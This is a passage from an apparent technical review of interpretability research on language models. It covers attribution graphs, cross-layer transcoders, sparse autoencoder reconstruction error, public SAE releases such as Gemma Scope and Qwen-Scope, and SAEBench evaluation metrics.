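If the latent fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the latent would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6.

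To test the graph, the team set groups of latents to the negative of their original values. Doing this to the latents for a number ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Claude answered 98, as expected if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. The experiment supports the separation into two paths better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic.

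### How reliable the graphs are

The interventions are a weaker test than they may appear. If a graph shows that latent A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment also holds the attention patterns fixed. Only the effect on C and the output is informative. The team often had to push latents to negative values instead of zero to change the output, and usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

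In a broader check on 20 prompts, the team switched off each latent in the graph in turn and measured how much the later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. In another test, the team made the same change to the original model and to the replacement model with its error nodes. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged more with each further layer, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

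Attention is the largest omission from attribution graphs. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Claude predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents on the correct option but didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as correct.

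Attribution graphs also omit latents that are inactive on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, some latents represented being unable to answer, and other latents suppressed them when the question was about a familiar name. The graph leaves out this suppression unless the analyst already suspects it and adds the inactive latents by hand. On some unusual prompts, error nodes hide most of the computation, and what these errors contain is a separate research question.

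The graphs also inherit the problems of sparse dictionaries. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger CLTs had more specialised latents, as with feature splitting in SAEs. This is one reason analysts group latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes a graph depend partly on the analyst's judgement.

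Labelling individual latents is difficult even in arithmetic. The team at first took the latent for 6 + 9 to be one for sums ending in 5, based on the texts that activated it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 gives another example, in which two latents both seem to represent green and fire when Claude is asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feeds latents that write numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed Claude's answer when it was asked about the code for green.

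The Anthropic researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the output on a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activate each latent, the usual basis for labelling latents, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding each latent's connections to later latents, which CLTs make available, improved the score to 0.381.

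### Whether writing to many layers is worth the cost

The alternative to a CLT is an ordinary transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two using two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They first rescale the effects on each node so that their absolute values add up to one. The completeness score is the share of these effects that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node.

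For example, suppose a latent gets 0.8 of its input from the prompt and 0.2 from an error node. The output gets 0.7 of its input from this latent, 0.1 directly from the prompt and 0.2 from another error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because both nodes get 0.8 of their input from sources other than error nodes. The replacement score is lower, at 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66, because errors accumulate along the path.

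On the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents for both methods, switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved these scores more than any other change the team tried. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Completeness was almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). CLT latents also did better on automated measures of interpretability.

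Much of the gain comes from shorter paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, and the CLT reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may misdescribe the model. In the per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, and the CLT's graph leaves this interaction out. CLTs and per-layer transcoders did about equally well in the tests that compared each replacement model's reactions with the original's, so CLTs have not been shown to produce more faithful graphs, only clearly more compact ones.

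CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, because each latent needs a decoder column for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. With equal training compute, they found CLTs better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and comparable on others. They added that per-layer transcoders, or even neurons, could still give useful results.

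The choice of sparsity rule matters for CLTs as well. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a paper led by ByteDance, points out that some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. Ordinary TopK gives each layer the same number of active latents. The paper's version first multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder columns, so that latents with large effects count for more. It then ranks all of a token's latents together and keeps the 360 strongest across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model. The paper compares four sparsity rules, each with 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens.

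| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The shared budget gave about 14 active latents to layer 16 and fewer than one to the last layer. It improved reconstruction in 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine. FVU fell slightly overall, but the replacement score rose by 0.04. Fixing the number of active latents also made it simple to skip the inactive ones when computing reconstructions, so each training step ran 2.9 times as fast.

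The comparison is weaker evidence about the other two rules. The JumpReLU CLT had lost 41% of its latents and never reached its target of 360 active ones, and its penalty differed from the tanh penalty in *Circuit Tracing*, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's recipe is worse. BatchTopK had an FVU of 27.0% during training, slightly better than the winner, and fell behind only after Zhuo and colleagues replaced the batch rule with fixed thresholds. They estimated a separate threshold for each latent, and the thresholds for rare latents turned out too high. A single threshold for all latents, which Bussmann and colleagues had used, might have avoided the problem.

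### What open tools adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme developed it with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs. The library, *circuit-tracer*, works with both per-layer transcoders and CLTs, and lets users test a graph by changing the values of latents. Its developers had tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters by November 2025, according to *Circuit-Tracer* (2025).

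The attribution graph has therefore spread more clearly than the CLT. Even Ameisen used per-layer transcoders in a later study of open models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). The study looked for signs that Qwen-3 models select a word before they output it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model correctly continues with "an". The graph for this prompt contains latents for "accountant", which activate latents for saying "an". Switching off such planning latents made "an" less likely where it was correct. On prompts where a model had failed to predict "an", multiplying the planning latents' values by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", the more common one.

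CLTs have since become easier to obtain outside Anthropic. Zhuo and colleagues released the weights of theirs, and they cite CLT-Forge, an open library from 2026 for training CLTs and building graphs from them. They also cite a 2026 post by Georg Lange and others, *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, for the observation that an early latent in a CLT can write to every later layer with little extra penalty. Lindsey and colleagues had raised the same worry about unfaithful circuits when they first proposed the design.

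## Reconstruction error that sparse dictionaries do not explain

Attribution graphs put reconstruction error in error nodes. This error, which researchers call the dark matter of SAEs, is often a fifth or more of the variance, and language models appear to use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes work by Samuel Marks and others, who built circuits out of SAE latents and found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the circuits.

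### What the error costs

Many papers report the rise in prediction loss that an SAE's reconstructions cause as a share of the damage done by replacing the activations with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4, on a scale where 0% is the model's loss with its residual stream set to zero and 100% is its original loss. Setting the residual stream to zero makes the model predict so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If the original loss were 3 and zeros raised it to 12, for example, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 3.16.

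*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* therefore also estimates how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the rise in loss is smaller than this figure may suggest, but a single SAE at a single layer caused that rise.

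The variance that an SAE misses is only a rough guide to how much its error degrades the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Dan Braun and others in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

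In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors in GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced each activation x with its reconstruction x̂, and separately with a random point at the same distance from x, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random points. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

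Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors building up over many tokens didn't explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token. The gap varied widely. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, but others did far more, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A purely random direction mostly points where they hardly vary, and the model reacts weakly to changes there. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved x along the difference between two other real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. This closed most of the gap, and nearly all of it at layer 6, though the result differed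 considerably between layers.

SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size, at least at some layers. This is only partly reassuring, because they still disturb the model about as much as an equally large change along directions in which its activations normally vary.

### Predicting the error from the activation

If the error were featureless noise, nobody could predict it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to do so with linear regression. They fitted a matrix W and a constant vector w that predict the error e = x − x̂ from x, which splits the error into two parts:

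linear error = Wx + w

nonlinear error = e − (Wx + w)

The split is useful because different faults should show up in different parts of the error. Suppose an activation x is 2u + 3v, where u and v are unit vectors at right angles, and the dictionary has a latent only for u. The error is 3v, which a linear map can compute from x as (x·v)v. A latent that wrongly ignores weak signals causes nonlinear error. With a threshold of 0.5, feature strengths of 0, 0.4 and 2 give errors of 0, 0.4 and 0, and no straight line passes through those three points.

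Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over dimensions. A separate regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

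In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. (In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.) For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total error for an SAE with n latents followed

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. The value never falls below 0.186, although that limit is an extrapolation beyond the widths Engels and colleagues tested.

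Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had a higher FVU (0.59, compared with 0.54), and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. The nonlinear part thus seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could still learn, though the differences are modest. It still affects the model's predictions, since both parts raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

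### Features too rare for the dictionary

The simplest explanation for the error is that the dictionary has too few latents for all the features. If so, the error should keep falling as the dictionary widens, and much of it should be linearly predictable. An SAE should also leave more structure in the error on kinds of text that were rare in its training data.

The first two predictions fit the linear error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives some support for the third. It took SAEs trained on web text and tested them on other datasets. At several dictionary sizes, the SAEs left patterns related to whitespace in code unexplained.

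But missing features alone don't explain why some error would remain however large the SAE gets. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses a simple model in which each feature is either present at full strength or absent, and the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α). The best SAE with n latents learns the n most common features, and the error from the missing ones falls towards zero as n^−α.

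### Features that need several dimensions

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE can approximate a circle with many latents that each cover a short arc. If such features caused the error, many latents should be used to represent them, leaving rarer features without any.

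Michaud and colleagues showed how this could happen. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered it. Suppose the loss on each curved feature falls as n^−β, where n is now the number of latents assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents learns grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only about six times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up so many of the latents.

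How much SAEs gain from extra latents depends heavily on the shape of the feature. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the gains stopped early on. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether features in real models behave this way or like the points at a fixed distance.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including years, colours, temperatures and days. They trained SAEs of five designs and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each concept. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupies. Most SAEs had some latents for a year's last digit and others for its decade.

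This confirms that SAEs spread curved concepts over many latents, but it doesn't show that these concepts cause much of the error. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance, and the reconstructions preserved the concepts' shapes. Shi and colleagues point out that curvature alone doesn't imply a floor on the error, since enough latents can approximate a curve closely. So far, curved features better explain why single latents are hard to interpret than why reconstruction is incomplete.

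### Signals that are nearly always present

A sparse code is badly suited to a signal present on most tokens, because representing it uses up an active latent on almost every token. Training may reach a lower loss by leaving part of such a signal out. This explanation requires that activations really contain dense signals, and that latents which fire very often aren't just a fault of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training itself produces dense latents, using Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents, they should have reappeared, but the new SAE had far fewer of them. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect.

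Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative, because code values can't be negative, so one latent can represent only one sign. Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair affects how uncertain the model's prediction is.

Sun and colleagues give good evidence that dense signals exist, but they studied signals that SAEs had already captured. The evidence that other dense signals remain in the error is indirect. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise and found that the error fell as a power of width, with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 activations. At 0.04, doubling the width removes less than 3% of the error, so a noise-like component would look much like an error floor. Nobody has isolated such a component in a real model.

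### A weak encoder

The encoder's single pass may pick the wrong latents or values even when the dictionary is good. If so, a more careful search with the same dictionary should remove much of the error.

Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds the code step by step, each time adding a latent that matches the remaining error and readjusting the values. With the original decoder and the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error. The encoder therefore seems to be a minor cause of the error. The test isn't quite conclusive, because the decoder was trained with the original encoder, and training a decoder together with gradient pursuit might have produced a better dictionary.

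### Using other layers and other objectives

Information from earlier in the model explains a small part of the error. Engels and colleagues predicted the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into that layer. Each SAE's output explained 6 to 10% of the total error.

*ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of the activations that a linear map can predict, trains an SAE on the rest, and then adds the linear part back. On Pythia-1.4B, this method explained 78 to 86% of the variance, less than ordinary SAEs did, but it degraded the language model's predictions less when SAEs replaced the activations at several layers at once.

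End-to-end SAEs are trained directly on how closely the model's output matches the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that these SAEs' reconstructions were far from the original activations but had little effect on the output. However, moving an activation along an end-to-end latent's direction changed the output no more than moving it along an ordinary SAE latent's direction. The closer output match is therefore not evidence that end-to-end training finds directions the model relies on more.

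### An approximation gap or a wrong assumption

The linear error looks mostly like an ordinary approximation gap, since it shrinks as dictionaries grow. The nonlinear error is harder to judge, but Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces most of it by getting the directions or strengths of its latents slightly wrong. To check their method, they used SAE reconstructions, whose features are all known, as artificial activations, and added noise either to these activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead, so it depends on real features being arranged much like SAE latents.

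The limit on active latents is another ordinary cause. The nonlinear error fell when L0 rose, which fits the evidence that many SAEs are too sparse. But this limit probably doesn't account for the whole error floor, because in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, raising the number of active latents (k) from 32 to 512 lowers the term that doesn't depend on width by only about a fifth.

The evidence counts against the claim that an activation is only a sparse sum of one-dimensional features, but not against the weaker claim, which Engels and colleagues adopt in their own model, that many features take this form. Some of the missing structure may also lie in how features combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations do not behave like arbitrary collections of latents. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's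 output, but artificial activations built from latents lacked this stability, even when they copied the statistics of real codes.

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error could have the wrong dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct activations that all lie along one direction. Two latents can tilt away from that direction on opposite sides, so that their components perpendicular to it cancel when both fire.

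A comment on the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* raises a question that could help separate the explanations. When adding the error back into a circuit restores its behaviour, researchers could test whether the linear or the nonlinear part is enough on its own. If the nonlinear part is enough, the error nodes might mainly be correcting mistakes that the SAE introduced. If the linear part is enough, the circuit is more likely to be missing features that a better dictionary could supply.

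## Designs used by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and public releases

Training SAEs on every layer of a language model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use SAEs that a laboratory or company has released. The design choices of a few groups therefore affect many papers besides their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each started with a different sparsity rule and have since borrowed a good deal from one another.

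### How each laboratory's design changed

Anthropic kept ReLU and the L1 penalty the longest. It used them on a one-layer model in October 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. In April 2024, it revised the penalty to include the length of each decoder column. It asked readers to treat that month's notes as preliminary results, but other groups built on them. In June 2024, Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with its own but adopted neither. By January 2025, it had moved to Google DeepMind's JumpReLU, but with its own training method. Its cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) combine JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, whereas Google DeepMind penalises the number of active latents.

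According to the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, other researchers mostly ignored Anthropic's way of training JumpReLU SAEs because it came without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. Most of them didn't use JumpReLU anyway, since BatchTopK was much easier to train. The post recommends the method to people who have given up on JumpReLU, and SAELens, an open library for training SAEs, now supports it.

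OpenAI introduced its TopK SAEs in June 2024, with direct control of L0 as one of the reasons, and released its code and the GPT-2 dictionaries. It has changed its design the least of the three. Its researchers still trained with TopK in the 2025 study of activation monitoring. (OpenAI has also tried training language models whose own weights are mostly zero.)

Google DeepMind published Gated SAEs in April 2024 and replaced them with JumpReLU SAEs in July. It used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, a large public release at the end of that month. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) explains that the team chose JumpReLU because it had performed slightly better than the alternatives and because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, co-wrote the BatchTopK paper later that year, but the team kept JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2. *Gemma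 Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) adds that JumpReLU makes it possible to directly penalise latents that fire too often.

Google DeepMind took some training settings from the other two laboratories. In Gemma Scope, each encoder row started as a copy of the matching decoder column, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's recipes. The team also scaled all activations by one constant, much as Anthropic did, but unlike Anthropic it kept each decoder column at length one. Both Gemma Scope releases used a learning rate of 0.00007, which is lower than in most other recipes.

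### Gemma Scope

When Lieberum and colleagues began their work, most SAEs for modern language models covered only the residual stream at a single layer. Many were for proprietary models, whose activations outsiders can't record. The team wanted to let researchers trace computations through a whole model, which requires SAEs at every layer.

Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each layer has SAEs for the attention head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Counting versions with different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000.

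The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one site in one layer take up about 100 tebibytes. Even so, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost no more than a tenth as much as regenerating them with the language model. Storing them also made it easy to train several SAEs with different sparsity penalties on the same activations.

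The SAEs' quality varies with the kind of text. They raised the language model's prediction loss least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mainly on English text.

### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

The second release came out on 19 December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the dictionaries have over 1 trillion parameters in total.

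| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, plus three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | All layers of all five models |
| Widths available at every layer | 16K, plus 65K for 2B or 131K for 9B | 16K and 262K |
| Layers with more widths | Mainly one middle layer in each of 2B and 9B | Four in each model |
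| Transcoders | 2B only | All models |
| Dictionaries that span layers | None | Crosscoders for all models, CLTs for 270M and 1B |
| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

Gemma Scope 2 has four SAEs at each of the three sites in every layer, one for each combination of two widths and two L0 targets. The five models have 188 layers in total, and each model has a pretrained and a chat version, so this part of the release contains about 4,500 SAEs.

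The training loss also changed. Gemma Scope 2 replaces the standard JumpReLU penalty with one that has a target L*:

penalty = λ × (2/L*) × (number of active latents − L*)²

The pressure to switch latents off grows with the distance from the target. If L* is 50, the pressure is ten times as strong with 100 active latents as with 55. This makes training stable near the target, but it can leave L0 too high. Zhuo and colleagues used the same penalty for the JumpReLU CLT that missed its target. They attribute the miss to the penalty becoming so weak near the target that the reconstruction error outweighed it.

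A second penalty discourages latents from firing on a large share of tokens. McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of it to eliminate all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that rarer latents were slightly more interpretable, which supports the penalty. However, Sun and colleagues had found that dense latents in Gemma 2 2B represent real signals. If Gemma 3 has similar signals, the new SAEs must spread them over several latents or leave them in the reconstruction error.

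The team also added a version of the Matryoshka loss. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says this was meant to reduce feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had found in the first Gemma Scope. McDougall and colleagues don't give absorption rates for the new SAEs, and they list as an open question whether Matryoshka training helps with feature splitting.

The crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in Gemma Scope 2 are Anthropic designs, and they take a lot of compute to train. To save time, the team initialised them with latents from finished single-layer dictionaries, skipping latents in later layers that were very similar to ones already chosen. L0 started high and fell to its target over 50,000 steps.

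Some of the transcoders and CLTs also have a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. For a transcoder, the prediction becomes

ŷ = Dc + b + Wx

The matrix W models the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents only need to model the rest. This lowered reconstruction error at the same L0.

For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the pretrained models' SAEs on conversations in which Gemma answered real users' prompts. Earlier results had suggested that this would work. When Lieberum and colleagues applied Gemma Scope SAEs from the pretrained 9B model to its chat version, prediction loss rose only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat version itself.

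### Releases from other groups

Llama Scope, released in October 2024, contains 256 SAEs for the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and combines ideas from all three laboratories. It used OpenAI's TopK rule, but took the length of each latent's decoder column into account when ranking the latents, as Anthropic's revised penalty does. It lowered k gradually during training and then converted the trained SAEs to Google DeepMind's JumpReLU.

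The non-profit research group EleutherAI followed OpenAI more closely. Its *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) is a set of SAEs for the residual stream of Llama 3 8B. It trained *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* with OpenAI's Multi-TopK loss so that users can change the number of active latents after training. The developers of EleutherAI's training library write, in a description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that they don't plan to support L1 because they consider TopK better. The library recomputes activations during training, whereas Google DeepMind stored them. Recomputing takes no disk space but makes it slower to try several settings on one model.

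The company Goodfire started from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, describes one SAE for layer 50 of the 70B model and one for layer 19 of the 8B model. Goodfire judged the SAEs partly by how well their latents could steer the language model towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring the responses from 0 to 10.

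In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, a set of 544 SAEs that covers the residual stream of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with two SAEs at every layer. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team used TopK with OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents, and nearly all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents. The team discarded activations with extremely large norms, which often came from the first token of a text. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, the team also trained SAEs 64 times as wide as the residual stream, compared with 16 times for the others.

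Alibaba Cloud reports training the Qwen-Scope SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth as many as Google DeepMind used for its narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. Ghosh et al. and Gerasimov et al. found that latents recur more reliably across runs when SAEs are trained for longer, so some of Qwen-Scope's latents may depend more on chance than they would have with more training.

The Qwen team presents its SAEs as tools for improving language models. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing a latent for Chinese removed the problem. In another, endless repetition happened too rarely for reinforcement learning to correct it easily, so the team strengthened latents associated with repetition. This made the model repeat itself more often during training, so that it could learn to avoid it.

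### Which choices converged

The table lists the main SAEs in each release and leaves out transcoders and dictionaries that span several layers.

| Date | Release | Sparsity rule | Site | Width | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI, for GPT-2 small | TopK | Residual stream and layer outputs | 33K and 131K | 32 |
| July 2024 | EleutherAI, for Llama 3 8B | TopK | Residual stream | 131K | Fixed by k |
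| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16K to 1M | Several values per site |
| October 2024 | Llama Scope | TopK, then JumpReLU | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 33K and 131K | 50 |
| January 2025 | Goodfire, for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | Based on Anthropic's April 2024 recipe | One layer per model | Not announced | 91 and 121 |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 |
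| April 2026 | Qwen-Scope | TopK | Residual stream | 33K to 131K | 50 or 100 |

All of these releases except Goodfire's use TopK or JumpReLU, so developers have moved away from L1 in practice as well as in papers. They have not converged on one of the two newer rules. Google DeepMind has stayed with JumpReLU, while the Qwen team chose TopK nearly two years after both became available. Only Google DeepMind adopted a Matryoshka loss.

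SAEs are most commonly trained on the residual stream, though several releases also cover other sites. SAE widths have hardly grown since 2024. Million-latent SAEs exist, but Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the guide to one part of Gemma Scope 2, recommends 64K or 256K latents for most purposes.

The releases also have broadly similar L0s, but these may be too low. Google recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 200 to 250 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The highest target L0 in Gemma Scope 2 is 150, so testing whether a higher L0 works better on Gemma 3 requires training new SAEs.

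### Why so many papers study the same layers

Gemma Scope has SAEs of all seven widths, from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents, for only one layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) and one layer of Gemma 2 9B (layer 20). These layers are a good choice for studying the effect of width without training a set of SAEs. Engels and colleagues, for example, used layer 20 of the 9B model to estimate how much error would remain in a very wide SAE.

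Researchers who train their own SAEs often choose the same model and layer. SAEBench and the Matryoshka SAE paper, for example, both use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This makes new SAEs easy to compare with Gemma Scope and with each other.

Gemma Scope 2 provides extra widths at four layers per model, and these layers may come to play the same role. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They also trained their own transcoders of different widths at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, one of the four layers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also relies on Gemma Scope 2.

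The drawback is that a result from one middle layer may not hold elsewhere. For example, Engels and colleagues found that a wider SAE has about the same nonlinear error, but this held only in the middle layers of Gemma 2.

Flaws in a publicly released dictionary can also be mistaken for properties of the language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons, but fewer do in the public transcoders for Qwen 3 4B. They attribute the difference to weak transcoders rather than to Qwen itself.

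## Evaluation metrics, SAEBench and its reliability

The best test of an SAE would be to compare its latents with a list of the features that the language model represents, but nobody has such a list for a real model, so researchers use proxy metrics. In 2024, most papers on new designs relied on L0 and reconstruction error, but an SAE can do well on both even if many of its latents are absorbed or compound. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more of what analysts care about, such as whether a latent can detect a concept and whether an analyst can remove one concept without disturbing others. They released it in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025, and SAEBench became the standard benchmark for SAEs.

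SAEBench has eight metrics. One measures reconstruction, one measures interpretability, and two measure how well latents detect concepts. The other four measure disentanglement, meaning whether different concepts have different latents.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

Setting a language model's activations to zero increases its loss. **Loss recovered** is the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's reconstructions instead of zeros. SAEBench computes it on 3,200 passages of web text.

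**Automated interpretability** uses a second language model, GPT-4o mini, as a judge. SAEBench picks 1,000 live latents at random. For each one, it shows the judge passages in which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and asks for a description of the latent. It then gives the judge this description and 14 new, unmarked passages, four in which the latent fires and ten random ones. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

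For a latent described as "references to bridges", the judge might pick three of the four bridge passages and wrongly pick one random passage. It would then be right about 12 of the 14 passages and score 0.86. If none of the random passages activated the latent, a judge that picked nothing would still be right about 10 and score 0.71. A score of 0.8 is therefore less than 0.1 better than picking nothing.

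### Concept detection

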